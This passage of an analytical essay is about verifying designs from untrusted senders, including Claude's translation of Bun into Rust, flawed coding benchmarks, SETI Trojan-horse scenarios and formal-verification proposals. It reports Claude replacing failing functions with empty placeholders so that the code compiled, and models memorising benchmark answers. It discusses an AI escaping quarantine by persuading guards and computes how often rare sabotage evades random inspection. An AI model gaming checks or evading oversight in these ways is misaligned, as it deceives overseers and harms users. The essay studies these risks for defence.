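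If those figures are right, the A-Lab was fairly good at making what it set out to make, and the critics were right about the larger claim. The robots' success at mixing and heating powders couldn't show whether the materials were new. To find out whether anyone has made a material before, people have to search the scientific literature, including for the same compound under a slightly different description.

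### Bun and its million checks

Software is cheap to build and test, so recipients can test it on a scale impossible for bridges. Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that this took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, so this is a company's account of its own product.

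Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The tests made 1,386,826 separate checks on one Linux system. Sumner didn't accept the translation until it had passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Other copies of Claude had reviewed each change with instructions to find reasons it was wrong.

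The precautions were necessary. At one point Sumner asked for code that the Rust compiler would accept, and Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled. Sumner changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

After the translation had passed every test, people still found 19 ways it had made Bun worse. The team has since fixed them all. One came from a line that both performed a step and checked the result. The line always ran in Zig, but its Rust equivalent ran only in the version for developers and not in the version for users, so part of Bun's development server stopped working in some cases. Another came from a placeholder value of 64 that Claude had left where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about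 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Kelley (2026) asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone would expect these tests to catch the new version's bugs when they had missed so many in the old one. Kelley created Zig and has a long-running dispute with Sumner, but the question is fair. Developers wrote the checks for situations they had thought of, and the 19 faults turned up in other situations. If the checks had instead been a random sample of everything users do, passing all 1.4 million would have shown that fewer than about two uses in a million go wrong.

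The Rust compiler provides a second check by rejecting many of the memory errors that occurred in the old version, whichever inputs the tests use. But about 4% of the new code is in sections where Rust permits operations that the compiler can't check. The compiler also can't check whether the code does what Bun is supposed to do, so it accepted the placeholder value of 64.

Sumner also released the new version in stages. Bun's users could try it before the official release, and in June Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Staged release suits Bun well because users can usually go back to the previous version if something breaks, though that wouldn't help if a flaw had already let someone steal their passwords.

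Tests can also reject good work. AI companies measured their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

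More than a third of the audited problems had tests that required details the task didn't specify. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that called it anything else failed. Nearly a fifth of the problems had tests for features the task didn't mention. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

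OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. This fault is worse for a recipient than tests that reject good programs, because the recipient would more easily notice a good program being rejected than a bad one being accepted.

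The February audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. The tests and original fixes were public, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of them from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered a detail from the project's published release notes. A recipient can guard against this by writing some new tests after the program arrives and keeping them secret from the sender.

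## Where do blueprints and programs in an alien message fall?

Bun's users can report a fault to its developers or go back to the old version. People who received a program or blueprint from another star would have nobody to ask about a fault, and they might not be able to undo what they had built.

### From *A for Andromeda* to *Pluribus*

In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC series by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists receive alien instructions for an advanced computer and build it. The computer then gives them instructions for making a living being, Andromeda, and tries to use her to take over humanity. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), people build a machine from alien plans without knowing what it is for, but it carries a small crew across the galaxy and brings them home. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) describes the opening of the 2025 series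 *Pluribus*, in which astronomers detect a repeating 78-second signal with instructions for an RNA virus. Scientists make the virus, it escapes, and it joins everyone except 13 people into a single mind.

Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) recounts a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which people download an AI from space. It tempts them with new opportunities, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses their planet's resources to transmit itself to others. The physicist Richard Carrigan proposed in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that scientists should decontaminate alien signals, much as they might quarantine rocks from another planet. In a 2006 paper, summarized in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), he added that a message could easily be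 too large for anyone to tell what it was meant to do.

### How a message could explain a computer

Turchin describes a hostile message with five parts:

1. **A beacon.** Something obviously artificial, such as a star surrounded by huge structures, attracts astronomers from a great distance. They then find a weaker signal nearby that carries the information.
2. **A language lesson.** The sender transmits pictures line by line, as early television did. A picture of a transistor next to a symbol teaches the symbol.
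3. **Bait.** The sender gives people a reason to continue, such as cures for disease, power over their rivals, protection from a supposed enemy or access to a galactic internet.
4. **A blueprint for a simple computer.** A few tens of transistors or logic elements are enough for a basic design that can run any program, given enough time and memory.
5. **A program for that computer.** People wouldn't have to build the computer, because they could imitate it on one of their own at trillions of steps per second.

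Only the program is essential to the attack. Even a slow signal could deliver a large program, since 100 bits per second adds up to about 400 megabytes in a year.

An honest sender might also include programs. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, notes that compression can shrink a photograph from 27 megabytes to 0.4, with some loss of detail, but the recipient then needs a program to unpack it. He suggests that the sender teach a programming language through puzzles. From "1 ? 1 = 2", "1 ? 2 = 3" and "4 ? 0 = 4", the recipient can tell that the unknown symbol means "plus". About a dozen such symbols are enough to write any program. Recipients who had learned them could run programs without understanding them, just as people view compressed photographs without knowing how the compression works.

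Reading a real message would probably be much harder than these descriptions suggest. For A Sign in Space, a team transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Garrett (2026) reports in *Beyond the Beacon* that participants extracted the signal within days but needed another year to find the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids. He also warns that AI systems trained on human languages and images might produce a fluent, coherent decoding that is wrong.

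Content that people can check helps them interpret a message, because a wrong reading is very unlikely to turn a signal into a long list of correct proofs. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), Juba and Sudan asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate without any shared language or background, and studied the case in which one wants the other's help with a computation. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), they argued that such communication is feasible if the two have compatible goals and can verify whether they have reached them. Both papers consider a conversation, but people with a fixed message could also try many readings and keep those that produce correct answers.

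### What could the recipients check?

Mathematics would be the easiest content to check. The recipients could multiply factors to check a factorization, or translate formal proofs into a language like Lean and run their own checker. Proofs designed to be checked by sampling random parts also work in a one-way message.

Astronomical data would be harder to check fully. McConnell calculates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in a solar system would take less than 100 kilobytes. If the sender described its own system this way, astronomers could compare its planet's orbit with the regular rise and fall in the signal's frequency as the transmitter moved towards and away from Earth. They might also detect the largest planets, but most of the other objects would be too small to see.

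The message could also contain predictions, such as the mass of an undiscovered particle or the decade in which a certain star will explode. A precise prediction that came true would be strong evidence that the sender knew something people didn't. Garrett notes that the test might take years. Some claims would also be dangerous to test. Turchin imagines a message warning people that experimenting with a certain particle could destroy their planet. The warning might be sincere, or it might be a trick to keep people from a useful technology, and the obvious way to find out is to do the experiment.

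A program would be easy to confine and harder to understand. Proof-carrying code wouldn't work in its usual form, because an alien sender would never have seen the recipients' safety policy. The recipients could enforce much of that policy themselves by running the program in an emulator of the alien computer, with a fixed block of memory and a limit on the number of steps. The sender could still prove facts about what the program computes, such as that it sorts any list.

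An AI is also a program, so the recipients could limit its memory and running time in the same way. But those limits wouldn't show whether its advice was honest. Hein and Baxter say a weaker recipient can't have a proof of safety. Even if they are wrong, the sender would need an exact definition of "safe" before it could prove the AI met it, so the recipients would have to take most of the AI's advice on trust.

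Recipients would have the most trouble checking a blueprint for a machine that uses unfamiliar physics. Turchin gives the example of a message that tells people to compress ten kilograms of plutonium quickly to obtain a new source of energy. A physicist today would recognise this as a bomb, but a physicist in 1900 could have understood the instruction without knowing what would happen, because nobody had yet discovered plutonium or nuclear fission. In Turchin's version, the explosion affects the whole planet, which today's physicists might not foresee either.

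The RNA in *Pluribus* falls somewhere between a program and an unfamiliar machine. Biologists could work out which proteins it codes for and compare them with those of known viruses. They couldn't calculate everything those proteins would do in a human body, so they would have to make the virus and test it, and in the series it escapes from the laboratory.

### Hippke and Learned's argument

The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argue that nobody can certify a complex message as harmless. The argument of Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, goes roughly as follows:

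1. People can print plain text or a simple picture and study it on paper. Any harm would have to come from its meaning.
2. A complex message requires a computer. It may be compressed, and nobody can carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. Even TeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a full programming language.
3. The computer would therefore be running alien code, which might be malicious.
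4. No quarantine is perfect. Suppose the message contains an AI that claims to be a galactic library, and people run it on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. They have to talk to it to benefit from it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying.
5. If the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape.
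6. People must therefore either destroy a complex message or accept some risk.

Steps 2 and 3 are about code needed to *read* the message. This part of the argument is weak unless "harmless" means harmless with absolute certainty. A decompression program turns one string of bits into another. The recipients can run it in an emulator they wrote themselves, on a computer with no network connection, and copy out only the decompressed file. If they understand the method, they can write their own version and never run the alien one. The file might contain a persuasive lie, but so might plain text on paper, which Hippke and Learned accept.

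Step 4 replaces the decompression program with an AI that people talk to. This is far more dangerous, because the AI might persuade someone to let it out and so not have to break out of the computer.

Step 5 holds only if people keep the AI running and its yearly chance of escape doesn't shrink fast enough to keep the total risk low. At a constant 1% a year, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within a century, but only a 1% chance if people switch it off after a year. If the risk starts at 1% and better security halves it every year, the total stays below 2%, however long the AI runs. Hippke and Learned could reply that people would find it hard to switch off something so useful, and that the risk might grow as they came to trust it.

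They say much less about designs that have to be built, but their point is harder to answer. They ask whether people should build and release tiny robots that cure cancer without understanding how the robots work. A decompression program can do its job inside a sealed computer, but the robots are useful only inside people's bodies, so keeping them sealed up would prevent the cure as well as any harm. The recipients could first try them on a few volunteers, but if the robots can copy themselves, even a small trial might be impossible to reverse.

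Despite the paper's title, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. They believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, but give no figures for either. They also advise anyone sending messages to other stars to use plain text, images and music in a simple format, and never to include code.

Turchin shows how much the decision to run an alien program could depend on a civilization's chance of surviving without it. A program equally likely to save or kill the civilization would raise a 1% chance of survival to 50%, but would lower a 90% chance to 50%.

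### Computer viruses and Trojan horses

Carrigan's critics mostly responded to his idea that a signal might infect computers without anybody choosing to run it. The security expert Schneier (2005), in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called this the most bizarre threat of its kind so far. Marcus Leech, a former security area director at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, gave a detailed reply, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005).

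In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech makes generous assumptions about the aliens, such as that they have worked out from television broadcasts how computers on Earth group bits. But human hackers normally study the program they want to attack, or send it trial inputs and watch how it responds. A sender light years away can do neither, so it has to guess the details of the processor, the software and the network. Leech concludes that such an attack has practically zero chance of success.

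He assumes that the aliens are not vastly more intelligent than people. His argument probably holds without that assumption, because many of these details, such as which network standard became popular, are accidents of history that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

SETI researchers gave similar replies in Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* Andrew Siemion said that his group's searches only detect signals and don't try to decode them. He added that if an alien knew enough to attack his software, it would make more sense to attack satellite receivers or mobile phones. Milan Ćirković said that viruses work well because they are specialized, so one that could infect unknown computers would have to be general "to a fantastic degree". But he took the risk more seriously than Siemion and suggested keeping SETI equipment disconnected from other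 networks.

None of this helps if people run the program deliberately. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out in 2006 that a virus has to exploit a flaw in a particular kind of computer, but the sender of a Trojan horse can describe its own computer and rely on people to recreate it and run the program. Siemion doubted that humanity would ever blindly follow alien blueprints. He expected trust to develop in small steps, perhaps over thousands of years.

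Humanity wouldn't make a single decision, though Siemion may be right about what most people would want. If 1,000 groups had the message and each had a 0.5% chance of running the program, the chance that at least one would run it would be over 99%. Turchin expects some people to run it out of curiosity, and governments to run it for fear that a rival will do so first. Garrett adds large companies, some of which could study a signal with their own computing power and AI systems and have no obligation to share what they find. The 2026 version of the SETI community's declaration of principles calls for researchers to make their data openly available. Garrett writes that in most realistic cases, the raw data or the means of getting them will be widely available before anyone understands the data.

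Turchin would instead keep the signal's location secret and forbid anyone to run its programs or build its machines. Fewer groups could then make a mistake, but fewer could also find a flaw. Garrett doubts that controlling access is practical.

### A sender that cannot answer

An alien sender can't answer questions within a human lifetime unless it is nearby. Kepler-22, the source of the signal in *Pluribus*, is a real star about 600 light years away, so a question and its answer would take about 1,200 years. Siemion's small steps would be very slow, since ten exchanges would take about 12,000 years. The recipients couldn't question the sender in an interactive proof, ask what a symbol means or request a clearer version of a design they can't follow.

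The sender's silence also helps the recipients, because the sender finished the message before they chose their tests and can't adjust the contents to what they decide to check. They can also wait for their science to improve, because the message won't change. A physicist who put the plutonium instruction away in 1900 would have understood it by 1945. Turchin suggests waiting until people have their own superintelligent AI to examine the message, though he recognises that the many independent research groups are unlikely to wait.

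The recipients would lose this advantage if they ran an AI from the message. McConnell points out that programs can respond in real time, so people wouldn't have to wait for the sender. But such a program can also adapt to its guards. It would be safest to have the AI answer only questions from an interactive proof, whose soundness doesn't depend on who gives the answers.

The recipients also can't judge the sender by past dealings, because it has sent them no earlier designs, and they couldn't punish it for cheating.

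Finally, the sender didn't know the recipients in detail, which protects them against computer viruses. Cooper makes the same point about biological viruses. Those that infect people are closely adapted to human biology, so an alien one would probably do nothing. If an alien message contained RNA that worked in human cells, that would be alarming, because it would mean the sender had somehow studied people or the message came from Earth.

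The same ignorance makes an honest sender more dangerous. It might send plans for a refrigerator whose coolant is harmless to its own species but poisonous to humans. It couldn't add a warning because it wouldn't know what humans can breathe. Ignorance limits a hostile sender too, but Turchin thinks a sender that had succeeded many times would know what typical civilizations are like. Once people ran an AI from the message, the AI could also learn about them directly.

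### Do true theorems vouch for a blueprint?

Suppose a message contains 1,000 new theorems with proofs and a blueprint for a power source, and all the proofs pass the recipients' checks. That isn't enough to conclude that the sender is trustworthy and the blueprint is therefore probably safe.

Suppose that, before checking the proofs, the recipients thought there was a 10% chance that the sender was hostile. If all senders, hostile or honest, would include correct theorems, the recipients should expect 10 out of every 100 messages with correct theorems to come from hostile senders and 90 from honest ones. Checking the proofs therefore leaves their estimate at 10%, and checking another 1,000 theorems would not change it. The same is true if only half of each kind of sender would include correct theorems, because both numbers are halved.

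Theorems make good bait because a capable sender can produce them easily and people can confirm them. Suppose 10 of every 100 senders are hostile, and 90% of hostile senders would include theorems but only 50% of honest ones would. Then 9 hostile senders and 45 honest ones would include them, so the probability that a sender who includes theorems is hostile is 9 in 54, or about 17%, up from 10%.

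Correct proofs are evidence that the sender is competent. Suppose the recipients start with a 70% chance that the sender is honest and careful, 20% that it is honest but careless, and 10% that it is hostile. Suppose also that careful and hostile senders always get all 1,000 proofs right, but careless ones do so only 5% of the time. After a perfect result, the chance of a careless sender falls from 20% to about 1%. The chance of a hostile one rises from 10% to about 12%, because the result rules out most careless senders but no hostile ones.

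Checking some of a message's contents can also give evidence about unchecked contents of the same kind. If the message includes a catalogue of a million stars, astronomers could pick 300 at random and compare the entries with their own observations. If all 300 are right, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the entries they could have checked are wrong. This works because the sender couldn't know which stars they would pick. But it could guess which stars they wouldn't be able to observe, and lie only about those. A blueprint for unfamiliar machinery is like those unobservable stars, because the sender can expect that nobody can check it in advance.

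### What would change the suspicion?

The 10% is only an example, and the right starting figure is very uncertain. Hippke and Learned think the chance of a malicious sender might be very low. Turchin argues that it could be high, because an alien AI that spreads by radio would devote most of its civilization's energy to sending copies of itself. He estimates that people spend less than a hundred-millionth of their resources on messages to other stars. By his rough estimate, one infected civilization would send as many signals as ten million uninfected ones.

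This holds only if healthy civilizations are as uninterested in sending messages as people are. If they sent 1,000 times as much, only about one signal in 1,000 would come from the infected civilization. Turchin himself thinks the conditions for such an attack are not very probable.

His argument also applies only to messages that can make people transmit further copies, which a library of theorems and pictures can't do by itself. Leaving out programs and blueprints is therefore better evidence of good intentions than including true theorems, because a hostile sender would have to give up its attack to leave them out. The reader of Centauri Dreams expected a benevolent sender to understand this and keep its message fairly simple.

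For example, suppose 80% of honest senders but only 1% of hostile ones would send a message without any machine to build or large program to run. Such a message would lower a 10% suspicion that the sender is hostile to about 0.14%. If every other message contains a large program that nobody can analyse, receiving one would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 35%. McConnell's reasons for including programs mostly concern small tools, such as decompression programs, so these should raise suspicion much less.

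Pressure to act quickly would be another bad sign. Two of Turchin's baits, the promise of power over rivals and the warning of an enemy, rely on it. An honest sender whose message had travelled for 600 years would have little reason to make people build something before they understood it.

Astronomers could also look for the same message coming from other stars. If many stars sent it, and each started only after the signal from another could have reached it, the message would probably be spreading from one civilization to the next. The civilizations might be passing it on willingly, as members of a network. To test this, astronomers could check whether other signs of life from those stars continued or stopped around the time the transmissions began.

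## Where do designs from an advanced AI fall?

An AI system can answer within seconds, whereas a reply from another star could take centuries. Its users can choose what to ask for, send back what they can't follow and see how the system performs over hundreds of jobs. But an AI system may know its users far better than an alien could, because it learned from what people have written.

### What the engineers can ask for

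Suppose a coastal village asks an AI system for a device that turns seawater into drinking water, and a few engineers have to decide whether to build it. If the AI claims that no cheaper combination of standard pumps and pipes would do the job, the engineers can ask for a certificate, like the pair of multipliers for the furniture workshop. If they can't follow a clever layout, they can ask for a simpler one, even if it uses more electricity. They can also ask for evidence about each part, such as a test of the pump on its own. They would still have to test the whole device, because a design can have a problem even when no part is faulty, as the Millennium Bridge did. A second AI system can also look for flaws in the first one's work.

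Recipients can also ask many copies of the AI the same question without letting any copy see the others' answers. If the copies recommend different pressures for the same pump, at least some of them are wrong, but copies that agree may all be making the same mistake.

The engineers also build up a record over many jobs. If they examine one in ten designs, chosen at random, thoroughly enough to find any sabotage, an AI that sabotaged 20 designs would have only a 12% chance of escaping detection. But an AI that sabotaged a single important design would have a 90% chance, so random inspections are much better at catching frequent sabotage than rare sabotage.

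Each time engineers send a design back for revision, they risk missing a dangerous flaw in the new version. Their comments also teach the AI what they look for. It is safer to keep some tests secret and to abandon a design after finding a few serious flaws.

Training can have the same effect on a much larger scale. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that once people can't judge an AI's work reliably, their feedback may reward work that only looks good. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a worse possibility, in which an AI learns to recognise which tasks its evaluators can't judge and does whatever it likes on those. Its good record on the tasks they can judge would then be no evidence of how it behaves on the ones they can't.

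### Three versions of a water purifier

The village's specification requires the device to produce 1,000 litres of water a day, with at most 500 milligrams of salt per litre (seawater has about 35,000) and no gut bacteria in a 100-millilitre sample.

If the village sets no limits on the design, the AI might send instructions for making a porous material that nobody has made before. The engineers could soon find out whether it worked by making some, pumping seawater through it, and measuring the flow, salt and bacteria. But they would have to trust that it doesn't release anything harmful, that it will last for years and that it won't damage the sea after it's thrown away. Laboratories mostly test water for substances on a list, so they could miss one that nobody has thought of. This happened even with a treatment as simple as chlorine, which cities had used to disinfect water for more than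 60 years before chemists reported in 1974 that it reacts with natural matter in the water to form chloroform.

The village could instead allow only known parts and known physics. The AI might then combine an ordinary pump, an ultraviolet lamp and a commercial reverse-osmosis membrane, which lets water through but holds back nearly all the salt. The engineers could check much of this design with short calculations. Pushing water out of seawater through such a membrane takes a pressure of more than about 27 atmospheres. Once half of the water has gone through, the remaining seawater is twice as salty, and the pressure needed rises to about 54 atmospheres. A design that relies on a 40-atmosphere pump to turn half the seawater into fresh water must therefore be wrong.

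The engineers would still rely on the manufacturers' figures and on whoever assembles the device. They would also rely on the seawater staying roughly as it is, since an oil spill, for example, could ruin the membrane.

This restriction might leave the village with a device that performs less well, but physics limits how much electricity a better design could save. Turning half of a volume of seawater into fresh water takes at least about 1 kilowatt-hour per 1,000 litres of fresh water, and large modern plants use about 3. Even a material based on unknown physics could save only about two-thirds of the electricity those plants use, as long as energy and heat obey the known laws. A small device usually wastes more than a large plant, so a better design could save more. The new material could also be better in other ways, such as never clogging or costing a hundredth as much.

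The village could go further and ask for a mathematical model of the device with a formal proof that the salt in the water never exceeds the limit of 500 milligrams per litre. Suppose a sensor measures the salt once a second, and a valve shuts off the tap when the reading exceeds 400. The model assumes that the sensor is wrong by at most 50, that the salt rises by at most 10 per second and that the valve closes within two seconds. After a reading of 400 or less, the true level is at most 450. It can rise to at most 460 by the next reading and 480 by the time the valve has closed, which is within the limit. A proof checker can confirm this for every possible sequence of readings.

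But if the membrane tears, the salt might rise by thousands of milligrams in a second. The proof would still be valid, but people would be drinking salt water. The engineers can remove the assumption about how fast the salt rises by having the device collect the water in a tank, mix it and measure it before releasing it. They still have to trust the sensor, the valve, the mixing and the copy of the control program inside the device. The village has to pay for an extra tank, and the device will throw away some drinkable water because of the safety margin. The proof also covers only salt, so the engineers need other evidence about bacteria.

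Restricting the request may also let people use a less capable AI. In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined that a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem could save the world. He thought an AI with a huge store of fairly shallow mathematical patterns might be able to produce it. He didn't think this approach would work for an AI that helps solve AI safety, and he told Ngo that every AI output has effects in the world, even if people call the task intellectual. Choosing pumps and membranes from a catalogue likewise takes less knowledge than inventing a new material, so a narrower system might be enough for the second version of the purifier.

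### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to require formal guarantees for AI outputs in general. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends Necula's proof-carrying code to physical machines. Secure hardware would check a proof of safety before a machine acts, so a drone wouldn't fly and a DNA synthesizer wouldn't run without one. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, while people would control the specifications, with help from AI. The check wouldn't depend on the AI's intentions, since even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem.

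Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

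For the purifier's salt control, the world model consists of the assumptions about the sensor, the valve and the water. The specification is the 500-milligram limit, and the verifier is the proof checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A simulator that nobody can look inside ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and those proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. For example, the product of 83 and 97 doesn't depend on physical facts such as the behaviour of steel.

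People are too complicated to model in detail, so the proposal is to list a range of things they might do and prove the system is safe for all of them. A proof about the purifier could cover villagers pressing its buttons in any order, but not a villager removing the sensor, unless somebody had thought to include that.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) thinks these proposals promise far too much. Like Fetzer, he argues that proofs apply only to symbols, and he adds that nobody has a proof of this kind for any physical machine. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain faults but didn't show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk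 to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about its starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. He expects AI to help with proofs but doubts it will solve the modelling and measurement problems before it is too late.

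One reader called parts of Dickson's argument a straw man, because it could be enough to prove something narrower about a DNA synthesizer, such as that it never makes certain known pathogens. That is a much more realistic goal. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection applies fully to that claim. He is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues when he says that supporters mostly want failure rates of zero, because their definition also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

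Omohundro replied that engineers can design new machines to be easy to verify instead of having to verify existing ones. The purifier's holding tank is a small example. He added that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. A frictionless weight on a spring keeps the same total energy, so we can work out the farthest it can swing without calculating each movement. This works well for systems with a few simple laws, but there may be no similar method for a human body or a large neural network.

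Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They give three answers:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a small chance ε of being wrong at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n.
2. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.
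3. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

The third answer is right, and is a good reason to ask for a model. The first answer shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If the purifier's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong each day, a proof covering a year gives only about 69% confidence. People also have to estimate that daily chance, and they can get it badly wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did when they judged the errors in their own calculations. The second answer doesn't help a weaker recipient much. Even if the AI contains an accurate model, people would still have to find out whether the model it gives them is accurate.

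Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Its wiring could differ from the plans, or someone could have added a secret way in. Users of an online AI service can't inspect the machine at all. The village's engineers could compare file fingerprints to confirm that the purifier contains the right program, but they can't compare a membrane with its description so exactly. Dickson thinks guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

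### What the projects had delivered by 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is supporting this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade countries to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers".

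The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a machine-learning project because ordinary AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, says that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

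One team from the earlier plan studies medicine supply. By mid-2026 it had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. It was also working with companies to build and test AI systems. ARIA doesn't report a finished physical system with a guarantee, and it lists water treatment only as a possible application.

Smaller results exist for software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and his team proved in Dafny that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and addition has an unusually clear specification. Ammann recounts that in an older American military programme, software components that people had verified, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood long attacks by expert testers on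 real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

This record fits Dickson's expectation that formal methods would keep succeeding with software before they succeeded with the physical world. It doesn't show that he is right about what is possible, because ARIA dropped its physical projects mainly in response to faster AI progress, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. In her thesis, Ammann also accepts much of his argument. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and that other parties need a good reason to believe a proof is about the system they actually have. Another critic, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

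### Can AI help weaker reviewers?

Most designs won't come with a proof, so people will have to review them, probably with help from AI. Like Christiano, Leike expects this to work because a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. To measure how much the AI helps, he recommends putting a subtle flaw in a copy of a real answer, showing each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy at random, and comparing reviewers who have an AI assistant with those who don't. In an earlier experiment with text summaries, people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by AI. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that reviewers might recognise that somebody has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it.

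Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the benefit of AI help in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's AI model Gemini and had careful human raters establish which were accurate. An AI checker then searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of the 50 verdicts that agreed with the majority. The researchers also recruited 475 people online to judge the sentences.

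| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences it was least sure of, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. People relied on the AI too much when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence, and they did better when they saw only search results and quotations. Once they had more practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse.

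In the combined method, nobody rechecked the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident, and the published percentages imply that it was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Those mistakes make up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best result. Asking the same AI 50 times hadn't exposed them, because its repeated verdicts shared the same mistake.

A reviewer that shares the author's blind spots can miss the same faults in a design, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Copies of Claude both wrote and reviewed the new version of Bun and missed 19 faults, though the tests missed them too. This is a reason to use a critic from a different developer, but different AI systems learn from much of the same text and may share mistaken beliefs about a pump or a chemical.

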